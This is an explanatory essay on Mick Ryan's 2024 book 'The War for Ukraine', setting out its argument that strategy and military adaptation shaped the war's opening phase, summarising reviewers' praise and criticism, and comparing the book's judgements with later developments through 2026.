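# Mick Ryan's "The War for Ukraine" (2024) on strategy and adaptation

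## The book, its argument and its sources

*The War for Ukraine: Strategy and Adaptation Under Fire* is a book by Mick Ryan, a retired major general of the Australian Army, about the opening phase of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine. Ryan argues that nothing shaped that phase more than the quality of each side's strategy and how fast each side learned and changed once the fighting had begun. The Naval Institute Press published the 360-page hardcover on 13 August 2024, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's page for the book.

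According to Nicole's *Learning Victory*, Ryan commanded units from platoon to brigade, led several of the Australian Army's reform programmes, and studied at Johns Hopkins University and two US Marine Corps colleges. He is now Senior Fellow for Military Studies at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington also lists him as a non-resident fellow in its notice for *Book Event* (2024). His earlier book *War Transformed*, a general study of twenty-first-century conflict, came out on 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion.

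### The war up to July 2023

The outline below takes the events of 2022 mostly from two articles Ryan wrote that year: *How Ukraine is winning in the adaptation battle against Russia*, for Engelsberg Ideas, and *Winning The Adaptation Battle*, for his newsletter. The account of the Wagner mutiny comes from Ehrman (2024), *The War for Ukraine and Downfall*.

- February 2022: Russia invades from the north, north-east, east and south. Its leaders expect a coup de main, a sudden blow that topples the Ukrainian government within days.
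- March and April 2022: The blow fails. Russian forces retreat from around Kyiv and concentrate on the Donbas, the eastern region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces. Moscow puts a single general in charge of the whole campaign.
- July 2022: Russia completes its capture of Luhansk behind massed artillery. Ukraine receives HIMARS, an American rocket launcher accurate at long range, and begins to hit Russian ammunition depots.
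- September to November 2022: Ukraine retakes most of Kharkiv province. Russia changes commanders again, pulls its troops out of the western part of Kherson province and starts large missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's power grid.
- December 2022: Ukraine strikes two airbases inside Russia with converted Soviet reconnaissance drones.
- June 2023: Ukraine opens a counteroffensive. Wagner, a Russian private military company, marches on Moscow to make President Vladimir Putin withdraw an order placing it under the Defence Ministry, and then turns back.
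- July 2023: NATO leaders meet in Vilnius. Ryan ends his account here, with the counteroffensive in its first phase.

That is a little under seventeen months, which several readers of the book round up to eighteen. The war has since continued for more than three years. Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*, found that the front line changed little between May and November 2026 and that the two sides were deadlocked over the Donbas. In early December, Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, reported that the European, Ukrainian and US governments were preparing for peace talks with Russia.

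### The central hypothesis

Ryan set out the book's hypothesis in a newsletter post while he was still checking the copy edits. He wrote that many factors affected the course of the war, but that strategy and adaptation have been "of overriding importance". He said the Ukrainian and Russian approaches differed most in these two areas, where Ukraine "arguably" has "at times developed an asymmetric advantage over Russia", meaning an edge that Russia could not match in kind.

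The words "at times" limit Ryan's claim to spells of Ukrainian superiority, so a later Russian recovery would not count against him. The printed sentence may not include them. Nicole, who follows Ryan's phrasing almost sentence for sentence in a review for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, keeps "arguably" but has no "at times", though Nicole may have trimmed the words. If the book lacks them, Ryan is describing a lead that lasted through the whole period, which is much harder to defend.

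The publisher's summary makes a stronger claim than either version. In it, the U.S. Naval Institute calls sound strategy and nimble adaptation "the two most important factors in deciding victory or defeat". Ryan's own sentence is about the course of one unfinished war. Nobody could have shown in 2024 what would decide that war, and the post does not claim to.

Ryan held the adaptation half of this view before the war supplied any evidence for it. In *War Transformed* he had already written that armed forces must be designed to win what he calls the adaptation battle, the contest in which each side tries to learn and change faster than the other. The war may have confirmed his prediction, or he may have interpreted it through a framework he already had. Probably both are partly true, which is a reason to examine closely how he defines his two terms.

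### What Ryan means by strategy and adaptation

Ryan writes on page 93 that strategy "is about generating an advantage over a competitor", in a passage that Rocky Mountain Navy quotes at length in *Book Shelf 24-21 ~ Talking strategic adaptation in The War for Ukraine* (2024). That definition is too thin to be of much use on its own, but Ryan gives a fuller sense of the term when he describes how strategy fails. Governments send armed forces after unclear or unachievable political objectives, with poor resources, unbalanced capabilities or bad leaders. So strategy here means how a state links its political aims to the military, economic and diplomatic means it has. In the pre-publication post, Ryan traces how the word acquired this broad meaning. It entered modern European use in the 1770s through a French translation of a Byzantine military manual, referred at first to the higher arts of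 military planning, and came to cover whole national efforts after the total wars of the twentieth century.

Ryan defines strategy broadly enough to include leadership, alliances, public persuasion and the industrial base. On his terms, Western arms deliveries and the number of shells on each side are results of good or bad strategy rather than rival explanations for how the war went. Mykola Bielieskov of Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies, in an endorsement on the U.S. Naval Institute's page, was reminded by the book that superior supply of munitions and materials wins wars of attrition. A reader with a narrower idea of strategy would call that supply a third factor, alongside strategy and adaptation. Ryan's broad definition makes the hypothesis hard to refute as a statement about causes. It is more useful as a comparison, because one can check whether and when Ukraine matched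 aims to means better than Russia did.

Adaptation means learning from experience and changing equipment, tactics, organisation or policy to become more effective. Ryan's *Winning The Adaptation Battle* starts from a remark by the British historian Michael Howard that whatever doctrine an army is working on in peacetime, it has probably got it wrong, and that what matters is its capacity to get it right quickly once war comes. Coyle, reviewing *The War for Ukraine* for the Australian Naval Institute, notes the book's observation that adaptation and innovation are not the same as greater effectiveness.

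Ryan follows adaptation at several levels. Tactical adaptation is learning by units on the battlefield. Strategic adaptation changes national or military policy, as when a government mobilises its industry for war. The operational level, between the two, covers the planning and running of campaigns.

The artillery contest of mid-2022, as Ryan described it that year, shows how an adaptation battle runs. Russia had lost many infantry near Kyiv, so in the Donbas it led its advance with massed guns directed by drones, and at one point it had a twelve-to-one superiority in artillery. Ukraine could not reach enough of those guns. It campaigned abroad for longer-range weapons, got HIMARS, and used them against the depots that supplied the guns. Estimates that Ryan cites in the Engelsberg Ideas essay put Russian fire at 12,000 to 15,000 rounds a day before the strikes and around 6,000 after. Russia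 then had to rework its supply system to survive such attacks. Each improvement worked until the other side countered it, which is why Ryan cares more about the speed of learning than about any single weapon.

### Structure and evidence

The book has fifteen chapters in two parts of roughly equal length, and Ryan alternates between Moscow and Kyiv throughout. Part one, on strategy, compares the assumptions with which each side entered the war, the leadership of Putin and of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and each side's theory of victory, meaning how it expects its actions to bring about the outcome it wants. Ukraine's is the "strategy of corrosion", an effort to wear away Russia's capacity to fight. Part one also covers American and NATO support for Ukraine, and closes with seven observations for strategists. Klug (2025), in a review of *The War for Ukraine* for the US Army War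 College, lists the last of these as the need for strategy to adapt constantly, which leads into part two.

Part two begins with the reforms both countries made to their armed forces in the decade before the invasion. Ryan treats these reforms only as a starting point, since nobody can fully predict how a force will behave once fighting starts. He then examines Russian and Ukrainian adaptation at each level and ends the part with observations on how armed forces learn. In a separate conclusion, he considers what the war has changed about warfare and what it has not. He puts the importance of people first among the things that have not changed, ahead of any technology.

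Ryan relied on research trips to Ukraine, interviews, many conversations and a large body of published work, but he did not have access to the archives. In his post, he quotes the book's description of itself as "the story of part of a war", partial because the fighting had not ended and much about it remained hidden. On page 93 he asks for "a degree of humility", since outsiders cannot see many of the decisions and the classified documents are still closed. He argues that incomplete knowledge is still worth having if it helps someone prepare.

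Ryan also distinguishes "lessons" from "lessons learned", which he defines as observations that an institution has acted on. As Nicole notes, he calls the book's findings simply "lessons".

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers have mostly liked the book, and most of them work in or near defence, the field it addresses. Klug, a retired US Army colonel, calls it "superb" and "essential reading" for national security professionals. Nicole, a policy adviser in the Canadian government, gives it The Cipher Brief's top mark, four trench coats out of four. Coyle calls it a "forensic analysis" and ranks Ryan at the very top of contemporary military thinkers. *War in Ukraine* (Hoffman, 2025), a review of three books in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, recommends it for command and staff colleges. But Hoffman has a connection to the book, because Ryan draws on his *Mars Adapting*,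 a study of how armed forces change in wartime, and has called that study superb in print.

The more reserved reviews are more useful. Ehrman, a retired CIA analyst writing in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, praises a "concise and highly readable" account. But he warns that intelligence readers will already know its main finding, that Ukraine's strategy, leadership and learning had been better than Russia's. He also thinks Ryan is too hopeful that Putin's miscalculations will end his rule. He points out that isolated leaders of brittle regimes can last for decades, as in Cuba and North Korea.

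Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier's *Searching for success in the war in Ukraine* (2024), expects the book to serve as "an early benchmark" for later studies. He rates the half on adaptation above the half on strategy because he finds the military account largely separated from the politics on which both sides' plans depend. Hoffman, however, singles out the strategy chapters as excellent. They seem to disagree because Hoffman admires Ryan's analysis of the two theories of victory, while Huminski wants to know how either could end the war.

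### The charge that it favours Ukraine

Two reviewers in Pakistan object that the book as a whole leans toward the Ukrainian side. Shahid, reviewing *The War for Ukraine* for the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, grants that Ryan tried to consult Russian sources but finds that he often falls back on a conventional Western, pro-Ukrainian account. She criticizes him for not mentioning Ukraine's difficulties with conscription and thinks he is far too optimistic about Ukrainian strategy. Saeed (2026), in *Mick Ryan. The War for Ukraine*, a review for the *Journal of European Studies*, calls the lean understandable on moral grounds but wants more scrutiny of Ukraine's mistakes and weaknesses. Both otherwise recommend the book.

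Ryan openly supports Ukraine. In his post, he hopes the book will help Western countries "to better assist Ukraine to win the war". Taking a side is not an error in itself, and it did not lead him to dismiss Russia. One of the chapters on Russia is titled "Not Idiots". In another, which Coyle quotes, he judges Russia's performance "at times" to have been "professionally awful" but says its forces still learned.

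The problem lies more in Ryan's uneven access to the two sides. He could travel to Ukraine and interview people there, but he describes no such access to Russia. Shahid herself acknowledges that Russian military literature is hard to obtain. An author in that position would see Ukrainian learning as it happened but notice much of Russia's only when it appeared at the front, which would tend to make Russia look slower than it was. Ryan warns of this gap in general terms on page 93, but his warning does not correct for it. In SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025), a report for an American think tank, he wrote that Russia had learned to learn better and faster.

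Conscription, by contrast, was no secret, and Ukraine began drafting men on the first day of the invasion. The omission is partly excusable because Ryan's account ends with Vilnius in July 2023, a month before Zelensky dismissed every regional recruitment chief after a corruption inquiry. But Ryan writes, on pages 103 and 104, that resourcing a strategy includes allocating personnel to the right parts of government and the armed forces. By that standard, how Ukraine found its soldiers belongs at the centre of a comparison of the two strategies, and Shahid is right to regret its absence. The account also leaves out a hard test of Ukraine's strategy, the counteroffensive that was just beginning when Ryan stopped and later stalled well short of the Sea of Azov.

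## The rival strategies of Russia and Ukraine

In Shahid's summary of the book, Russia's plan of February 2022 depended on three beliefs. Russian leaders expected Ukraine to give in to a swift blow. They thought Ukraine's army was as weak as it had been in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and sent forces into the Donbas. And they assumed that the West's dependence on Russian energy would keep it from doing anything that mattered.

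Russia expected the government in Kyiv to fall within days, the Ukrainian army to be weak and the West to stay passive, and these beliefs reinforced each other. If the government fell that quickly, the quality of its army would hardly matter and Western governments would have nobody left to arm. If it survived, Russia would need to be right about both the army and the West.

In a July 2025 article for the Lowy Institute, Ryan explained how each belief failed. Zelensky said he needed ammunition, not a ride, and the country united behind him. Ukraine's army stopped the advance on Kyiv and drove the Russians back across the northern border. Saeed notes that the army had been decentralising its command and moving towards Western standards since 2014. NATO governments, which had done little in 2014, greatly increased their military and intelligence support.

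Ryan oversimplifies when he says events disproved all three assumptions within 24 hours. Russian troops stayed near Kyiv for more than a month. Russia partly achieved its quick victory in the south, where it had secured the city of Kherson by 2 March, as Ryan recounted in his autumn 2022 essay *A tale of three generals* in Engelsberg Ideas.

Many others also misjudged the war. Watling reports in *Why didn't Ukraine fall?* that a week before the invasion, the US government was certain Russia would take Kyiv in 72 hours. Cancian (2022), in *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational*, argued that the Russian assumptions rested on solid pre-war data and that Putin took a rational gamble and lost. The Ukrainian government, according to Watling, wrongly expected political destabilisation followed by a limited offensive in the Donbas. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the general who defended the capital,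 later said he could not have imagined aggression on such a scale.

But Syrskyi had moved his troops out of their barracks anyway, whereas Putin relied entirely on one reading of Ukraine. Ehrman describes Putin's army as understaffed, badly trained and weakened by corruption, so he had little to fall back on when that reading proved wrong. This difference between the two sides supports Ryan's argument better than the bad forecast does.

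### Putin as a strategist

On page 94 Ryan writes that Putin "appears to be a good opportunist but a poor strategic thinker". Ehrman finds the grounds for this judgment throughout the book. Putin believes that Ukraine is not a real nation and that Russia is entitled to imperial greatness, so he saw no reason not to take over Ukraine. During the pandemic he also withdrew into a shrinking circle of hardliners who agreed with him.

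Ryan briefly thought that the second problem might be easing. His Foreign Affairs essay *Russia's New Theory of Victory* (2022) cited the US intelligence chief's view that Putin was now better informed about daily operations. The improvement does not seem to have lasted. Re: Russia reports that at a meeting in June 2026, Putin insisted that infantry assault units could deliver victory while soldiers from those units tried to tell him that Russia had fallen behind in drone warfare. *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that in December the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said Putin was receiving a far more optimistic picture than US intelligence supports.

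When the quick victory failed, Putin kept his aim and looked for another way to achieve it. Ryan writes on pages 37 and 38 that Putin decided the West would tire first, and he considers this strategy dangerous for Putin. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Russia would withhold gas from Europe and wreck Ukraine's power supply, wait for aid to shrink, and then attack again with newly mobilised troops.

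In May 2022 Ryan thought Moscow had "constantly downgraded" its political goals, but on page 23 of the book he says Putin has shown no willingness to adapt them. The later judgement has held up better. Culverwell reports that Moscow still demands the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that its army has failed to take.

Some analysts credit Putin with more strategy than Ryan does. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment finds two constant goals behind his decisions, protecting his regime at home and surrounding Russia with a sphere of influence. For Ryan, however, a good strategist must also match means to goals. *Demystifying the Enemy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, poses a greater challenge to Ryan's view. It credits Putin with correctly judging that Western support would have limits and that China and other non-Western countries would keep working with Russia, and outlasting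 the West depends on both judgements.

In his Diplomatic Courier review, Huminski objects that the book leaves out Moscow's view of the war as one front in a larger contest with the United States and NATO. The German Marshall Fund's *Putin's Revolution and War at a "Historical Crossroads"* likewise describes Putin as organising Russia for a confrontation with the West meant to dismantle the American-led order. If they are right, wearing down the West has always been a large part of the war's purpose, not just a fallback, and Putin may tolerate losses that look senseless if the only gain is a few square miles of Donetsk.

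### The strategy of corrosion

Ryan introduced the idea of corrosion in a May 2022 newsletter essay, which Low (2022) condensed in the blog post *How Ukraine's 'Corrosion' Strategy Has Thwarted More Powerful Russian Army*. Ryan argued that Ukraine was attacking the Russians where they were weak while using some of its combat power to delay their main forces. He linked this to the "indirect approach" of Basil Liddell Hart, a British theorist who held that attacks seldom work unless they catch the opponent unready.

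In the book, Ryan contrasts corrosion with two kinds of strategy described by the German military historian Hans Delbrück. A strategy of annihilation aims to destroy the enemy's army, ideally in a decisive battle, so that its government has to accept terms. A strategy of exhaustion aims to wear the enemy down until fighting on seems worse than settling, and it can use blockade, raids and the occupation of territory as well as battle. In RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026), Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin give Germany's rapid defeat of France in 1940 as an example of annihilation and Ulysses Grant's grinding down of the Confederate army in the American Civil War as an example of exhaustion.

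Ryan distinguishes corrosion, Ukraine's strategy, from both annihilation and attrition. Ukraine could not destroy the whole Russian army or sustain trading losses with it man for man, so it attacked what the rest of the army needed to function, such as fuel, communications, engineers and senior commanders. It also tried to influence what Russian soldiers and foreign publics believed.

Kyiv is Ryan's main example. Ukrainian troops fought the Russian columns to a standstill, got behind them, and attacked supplies and command posts, which left front-line units short of what they needed to keep going. Defeats and shortages lowered Russian morale, and Ukrainians lowered it further by publicizing Russian failures on social media. Ryan connects the low morale with desertions and refusals to fight. The same posts reached audiences abroad, where Ukraine's resistance was already persuading governments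 to help. After Russia withdrew from the north, Ukraine could ask for more and better weapons as a country that had shown it could win.

The "intellectual" part of corrosion is harder to identify. Ryan's example is a Russian attempt to cross the Siverskyi Donets river in May 2022, which left at least a brigade unable to fight. He thought it showed commanders under pressure losing their ability to assess risk, but they may just have been bad at river crossings.

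It is also unclear how much of the damage Ukraine caused, because an army as corrupt and undermanned as the one Ehrman describes will partly corrode by itself. Ryan predicted in his essay that another major setback could bring a total collapse in Russian morale, but Russia suffered two within six months, in Kharkiv and Kherson, and its army kept fighting.

Hoffman finds the concept useful enough to recommend further case studies and possible adoption in military doctrine. He presumes that it sits between annihilation and exhaustion. Huminski thinks it helps explain some of Ukraine's actions but not all. The 2023 counteroffensive is clearly a poor fit, since Ukraine tried to break through prepared defences. The war plan of Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, also fits poorly. As Gentile and Radin describe it, the plan aimed to kill 200 Russians for each square kilometre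 lost and to eliminate at least 50,000 Russian soldiers every month. They call this attrition, which seems the right term.

The term "corrosion" is a good description of how Ukraine chose its targets in 2022. The case for treating it as a third category alongside Delbrück's two is weaker, because one of them, exhaustion, already covers attacks on supply, trade and the will to continue.

### Two theories of victory

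Ryan describes Russia's theory of victory as "the subjugation of the Ukrainian state", through a mix of occupation and political accommodation. Ukraine's theory is to undermine Russia's through will and endurance. Ukraine has the easier standard to meet, because it can succeed by keeping Russia from controlling the country or its government. In a later article for the Lowy Institute, Ryan wrote that Russia cannot win as long as Ukraine denies Putin this control.

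Ryan thinks Ukraine needs more than survival. It also needs a place in a wider security system, eventual NATO membership, and the recovery of its economy and democracy. He writes that a more enduring victory will require "postwar prosperity, reintegration, reconstruction, and justice" (p. 65). Hoffman welcomes this because people devising a theory of victory can concentrate on winning the fighting and lose sight of the better peace it is supposed to produce.

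Huminski's complaint about the gap between the military account and the politics applies here. He points out that force can achieve only some of the aims Ryan lists, though the fighting sets the conditions for the rest. It is much easier to see how attacks on supply lines helped push Russia out of northern Ukraine than how they would get Putin to accept Ukrainian security guarantees or bring anyone to trial.

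The British strategist Lawrence Freedman saw the same gap in the war itself. In *What if Ukraine loses?* (2023), written shortly after the period Ryan's book covers, he judged that neither side had a convincing route to military victory. A year later, in the New Statesman (2024), he thought Ukraine had a plausible strategy of hurting Russia and denying it gains, but no obvious way to force it to back down. Ryan can hardly be blamed for failing to solve this problem, but Huminski is right that a comparison of two theories of victory has to address it.

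### American and NATO support

Ukraine's theory depends on outside help, and Huminski counts Ryan among the critics of how slowly that help came. Kori Schake, a former US policy official, makes the complaint more fully in another book that Hoffman reviews. By Hoffman's summary, she argues that the Biden administration refused Ukraine's requests for advanced weapons until allies moved first or public pressure became too strong, so the weapons arrived months or even years after they would have been most effective. Such delays are especially harmful to a strategy of corrosion, because they give Russia time to disperse its depots and protect its command posts.

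Washington was worried about escalation. Hoffman suspects historians will find that its assessments ran against American interests, and he may be right. But nobody knows how Russia would have reacted to a faster schedule, and the fact that the slower one did not start a wider war does not answer that question.

In his Foreign Affairs essay, Ryan wrote that Ukraine needed Western aid to succeed on the battlefield, and that the best way to keep the aid coming was to keep winning. The problem is that a setback can threaten the aid Ukraine needs to start winning again, and Putin was waiting for such an opening. After the 2023 counteroffensive stalled, Ukraine had much less to show its backers, and the US Congress held up a large aid package for months before passing it in April 2024.

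### Seven observations on strategy

Ryan ends the strategy half of the book with seven observations (pages 93 to 105), which Rocky Mountain Navy lists with quotations. The three most general are that strategy matters, that leadership and will are essential to it, and that a state must integrate its own efforts with those of its allies.

- Assumptions drive success or failure. Ryan accepts that valid assumptions are hard to make, but says this does not excuse governments from doing their best to check them.
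- Strategy and influence are indivisible. People can see more of the world than ever, yet what they see and what is happening are often different, so deception still works. In the summer of 2022 Ukraine openly announced that it would retake the south. Russia rushed reinforcements there in August, and in September Ukraine broke through in Kharkiv.
- National resilience is a foundation for strategy. A government needs enough people, equipment and munitions for a long war, protection for civilians and infrastructure, and an industrial base that can expand.
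- Surprise is inevitable. Wars rarely go as either side or outside observers expect.

Few strategists would have disputed any of this before 2022. The observations are more interesting as criteria for judging the two sides, and Russia meets some of them. Its assumptions were badly wrong, but it has kept fighting for more than four years despite heavy losses, which takes considerable resilience.

### Strategic neutralization and the war since 2024

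By 2025 some of Ukraine's supporters had stopped assuming that the war would end. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ukraine's New Theory of Victory Should be Strategic Neutralization* (2025) proposes that Ukraine aim to make Russian attacks futile for as long as they continue, and build a secure, working state in the meantime. The plan relies on "functional defeat", in which an enemy force still exists but cannot do its job. The model is Russia's Black Sea Fleet, most of which Ukraine had driven into the eastern Black Sea by 2024. Commercial shipping had by then returned to pre-war levels without Russia's agreement.

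The proposal distinguishes this from attrition, which depletes an enemy's numbers and demands constant sacrifice from the side doing the depleting. Like corrosion, it targets logistics, coordination and mobility, but the two differ in the outcome expected. In his 2022 essay, Ryan expected the Russian army to crack, whereas under the Carnegie plan it is expected to stay in the field for years and keep failing.

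That is a more realistic starting point, but it would be hard on Ukrainians, who would have to rebuild under missile attack. The proposal calls the air the most dangerous domain and warns that any functional defeat will wear off unless Ukraine keeps adapting. It ends with the hope that Russian leaders will eventually ask whether the war is worth continuing, so Putin would still decide when the war ends.

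Events since then have counted against Russia's theory of victory. In *Russia's slow defeat*, published by the Lowy Institute in June 2026, Ryan argued that Putin was losing militarily, economically and by every other measure. The article put Russia's net gain in the first five months of 2026 at 17 square miles, with more than 9,600 casualties per square mile, compared with about 200 in 2025. The casualty figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, so they deserve some caution. Ratcliffe's assessment in December was less dramatic: "virtually a strategic stalemate", with Russia doing badly for the effort it was putting in.

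Putin expected the West to tire of supporting Ukraine, and he has been partly right. The Carnegie proposal noted the Trump administration's reluctance to tighten sanctions or send significant new military aid, and Ryan concedes that Putin's relationship with Trump is an asset. But Europe has kept funding Ukraine, whose own industry now meets more than half of its military needs. Ehrman warned against expecting Putin's mistakes to bring him down, and so far they have not. Gentile and Radin, who believe Ukraine is winning, report that more than 300 Russian soldiers are killed every day, yet there is little effective opposition in Russia.

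Ukraine has succeeded at denial but has achieved little beyond it. In late November 2026, Zelensky offered to stop fighting along the current front line without recognising Russia's annexations, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026). That would leave the occupied territories under Russian control for now and postpone much of what Ryan lists on page 65. The Kremlin has so far rejected all attempts to start peace talks. Ratcliffe thinks it may have to reconsider if Ukraine gets through the winter, because Putin has "essentially promised" that Ukraine will not.

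## How the two armed forces learned, and which learned better

Ukraine stopped Russia from taking control of the country only because its army kept changing how it fought. Russia's army changed too, and Ryan compares how the two armies adapted in the second half of the book.

An adaptation battle is a cycle. A unit meets a problem, somebody finds a remedy, and the remedy spreads to other units by word of mouth, orders or training. Then the enemy works out why its old methods have stopped working and finds an answer, which gives the first side a new problem. An army can fall behind at any step. For example, its officers may hide the problem, or a good remedy may never spread beyond the battalion that invented it.

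*Russia's Adaptation Advantage*, Ryan's early 2024 article in Foreign Affairs, describes how Russian forces adapted the protection on their vehicles. Ukrainians destroyed many Russian supply trucks during the advance on Kyiv, so Russian troops began adding improvised armour. This developed into metal cages around tanks and guns. The cages can crush an incoming weapon's fuse or set it off before the weapon reaches the main armour. In 2023 commanders issued formal instructions for building them, and Russia now offers them on vehicles it exports.

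The book covers both tactical and strategic adaptation, but the idea that each army could lead in a different one comes from the Foreign Affairs article. In *Adaptation War*, his report for SCSP, Ryan also counts passing lessons to other units and training reinforcements as part of tactical adaptation.

### Russia's slow start

Ryan begins his account of Russian learning with a chapter called "The Power Vertical", a Russian phrase for the chain of authority that runs down from the president. The chapter covers Russia's campaigns in Chechnya, Georgia, Syria and Ukraine in 2014. According to Coyle's summary, Ryan finds that tight central control, badly designed forces and a gap between theory and practice made it harder for the army to adapt. Russia did not face a large army with strong foreign backing in any of these wars, so it is unclear how much even an army that was better at learning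 could have learned from them.

Russia also spent the decade before 2022 reforming its armed forces. Ehrman describes the goal as a smaller, more professional force with Western-style technology. The army that invaded Ukraine fell far short of that goal.

Coyle also cites *dedovshchina*, in which second-year conscripts brutalise first-year ones and teach them to fear authority. Senior officers are afraid too, and rarely report failure because their superiors dismiss or demote commanders who seem ineffective. This stops the cycle at its first step, because headquarters cannot fix problems it doesn't know about.

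Russia still changed a good deal after it failed to seize Kyiv quickly. It put one general in charge, which turned several uncoordinated campaigns into the artillery-led offensive in the Donbas. According to Shahid, Russia also started using tanks as long-range fire support to keep them away from small attack drones.

Russia's infantry changed the most. In the Foreign Affairs article, Ryan describes how Russia moved away from mixed battalions, which had often proved too weak, and sorted its troops by quality. It treated poorly trained soldiers as disposable and sent them forward to exhaust the defenders before better troops arrived. Wagner did this with convicts at Bakhmut, and the regular army copied it. This adaptation was brutal, but it suited an army that had no time to train the men it had mobilised. Over the same winter, Russia built deep defensive lines in the south, so Ukraine's 2023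 counteroffensive faced a very different enemy from the one of 2022.

Ryan's chapter "Not Idiots" is about this recovery. Coyle says it examines how Russian command and support improved after their early incompetence. The title is presumably aimed at Western readers, and Huminski agrees in Diplomatic Courier that Western analysts have a blind spot about Russian adaptation. Huminski reads Ryan as saying that Russia can adapt, but usually more slowly and less efficiently than Ukraine.

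Dara Massicot, a specialist on the Russian military at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2025 that by early 2023 Russia had built a learning system connecting soldiers, arms manufacturers and universities. If she is right, Russia did much of the work of building it during the months the book covers, but Ryan could not see it.

### Ukraine's reforms and its weak point

Ryan observes near the end of the book that armed forces must establish a learning culture before a war starts. Ukraine had made some progress on this. In the SCSP report, he writes that Ukraine began moving towards a NATO-style military in 1997, that the change sped up after 2014 and again after the invasion, and that it is still incomplete.

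The shift to decentralised command helps because junior commanders can try a remedy without waiting for permission and tell neighbouring units about it directly. Huminski credits Ukraine's horizontal networks with making it more responsive than Russia, especially at the tactical level. Brigade commanders told Ryan that mobilised civilians brought computing skills, contacts in industry and a more flexible way of solving problems. By 2025 Ukrainian drone units could often update their software daily and change their tactics every week or two.

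Ryan wrote in the Foreign Affairs article that Ukraine can struggle to turn local lessons into common practice across its armed forces. Units often sent lessons up to their brigades and higher headquarters, but he wanted units to share far more with each other and thought top commanders would have to order it.

This seems at odds with the praise for Ukraine's horizontal networks, but both judgements are probably right at different scales. Informal contact works well among units that know each other and much less well across a force of several hundred thousand people. The army's structure did not help, because its brigades fought largely under temporary headquarters until 2025, when Ukraine began grouping them into corps. The corps were meant to improve coordination, but staff who stay with the same brigades should also find it easier to collect and pass on their lessons.

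Ukraine has done better in air defence. A team of analysts with technical and military backgrounds travels between command sites, works out the best methods and adds them to each update of the network's software. Infantry tactics are harder to distribute because people have to be retrained. In *Ukraine Builds New Forms of Offensive Manoeuvre* (2026), Ryan examined two counteroffensives that used new methods of attack. He thought the war might enter a new phase if Ukraine could "industrialise" those methods across its force. He had described much the same problem of spreading new methods more than two years earlier.

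### How Ryan's judgement moved

In August 2022 Ryan described Ukraine as winning the adaptation battle, and in December he still judged it to be ahead. Low (2022), in *How Ukraine Continues To Win the Crucial Adaptation Battle Against Russia*, summarised the December piece, in which Ryan saw Ukraine leading in three contests: armour against precision anti-armour weapons, air defence against aircraft and missiles, and uncrewed systems against the means of stopping them.

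By early 2024, Ryan thought the gap in quality between the two forces had closed. Ukraine was better at tactical adaptation and Russia at strategic adaptation, which he called more crucial for winning wars. Russia learned slowly from its front-line troops, but once it accepted a lesson, it could apply the change throughout its army and large defence industry. He made exceptions for long-range and naval strikes, where Ukraine had improved more. He warned that if the West did not respond, the worst outcome would be a Ukrainian defeat rather than a stalemate.

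When the book came out in August 2024, it described Ukraine as having generally learned better. Ryan had already written, in that article some months earlier, that Russia now held the more important lead. The two judgements are compatible because the book stops in July 2023, but anyone who read it as a description of the war in 2024 would have been misled.

In *Adaptation War*, Ryan found that both sides were learning faster. The Russians had become "fast followers" who copied Ukrainian methods and could expand their use faster than Ukraine could. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* gives the example of Russia's Rubicon drone units, which had standardised their procedures, become better at sharing lessons and become quick to change tactics.

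Ryan then asks whether any of this had made the two armies more effective. He uses the historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray's definition of military effectiveness as the process of converting resources into fighting power. Russia had turned its larger population and industry into a much bigger army, which he counts as effectiveness at the strategic level. But it had suffered two to four times Ukraine's casualties, and had added only about 12% of Ukraine's territory to the 7% it held before the invasion. It had taken most of that 12% in the first weeks, before it had learned very much. Ryan concludes that adaptation had done more for Ukraine's effectiveness than for Russia's.

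In 2024 Ryan judged that Russia led in strategic adaptation, which he considered the more crucial kind, but in 2025 he found that Russia had gained less from adapting. He can hold both views if strategic adaptation is necessary for victory but takes a long time to work, or works only when tactics are good enough to make use of it. Without some such qualification, his 2024 ranking of strategic above tactical adaptation looks too simple.

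In his 2026 writing, Ryan instead sees Ukraine ahead on the ground but reports a Russian lead in long-range strikes. *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) also puts Ukraine ahead on the ground. Some of the people Ryan met in Kyiv for *Return to Ukraine* (2026) thought Russia was modernising its strike systems faster than Ukraine and its partners could respond. He asks whether Ukraine has reached the limit of its ability to adapt to these strikes, since it needs foreign technology for many of its solutions.

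Some adaptations also make an army worse. In *Not All Adaptation is Good* (2025), Ryan suggested that Russia's new motorcycle assaults might be an evolutionary dead end.

### Industrial mobilisation

Ryan's strongest evidence for Russian strategic adaptation is its arms industry. He reports that by 2025 Russia was building 250 to 300 new tanks a year and had doubled its output of gunpowder and explosives in two years. Russia had not planned for industrial mobilisation when it invaded, so its decision to begin mobilising industry in late 2022 was a change in strategy.

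It is less clear how much of the expansion in production came from learning. Ryan quotes a study by Jack Watling and Oleksandr Danylyuk for the Royal United Services Institute, which found that Moscow already had a mobilisation plan and stockpiles to draw on. The state owned most defence enterprises, and they had a lot of spare capacity. A country with those advantages can expand production without learning anything new. Ryan treats the expansion as adaptation, but a good part of it came from Russia's preparation and size.

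Ukraine had to improvise more, moving factories away from the fighting and from Russian strikes. By 2024 it had more than 500 arms manufacturers employing over 300,000 people. Output tripled between 2023 and 2024 while capacity grew sevenfold, which suggests that a lack of money and parts, rather than of ideas, limited production. In November 2026, Ukrainians told Ryan that funding and foreign components were among their biggest difficulties in responding to Russian strikes.

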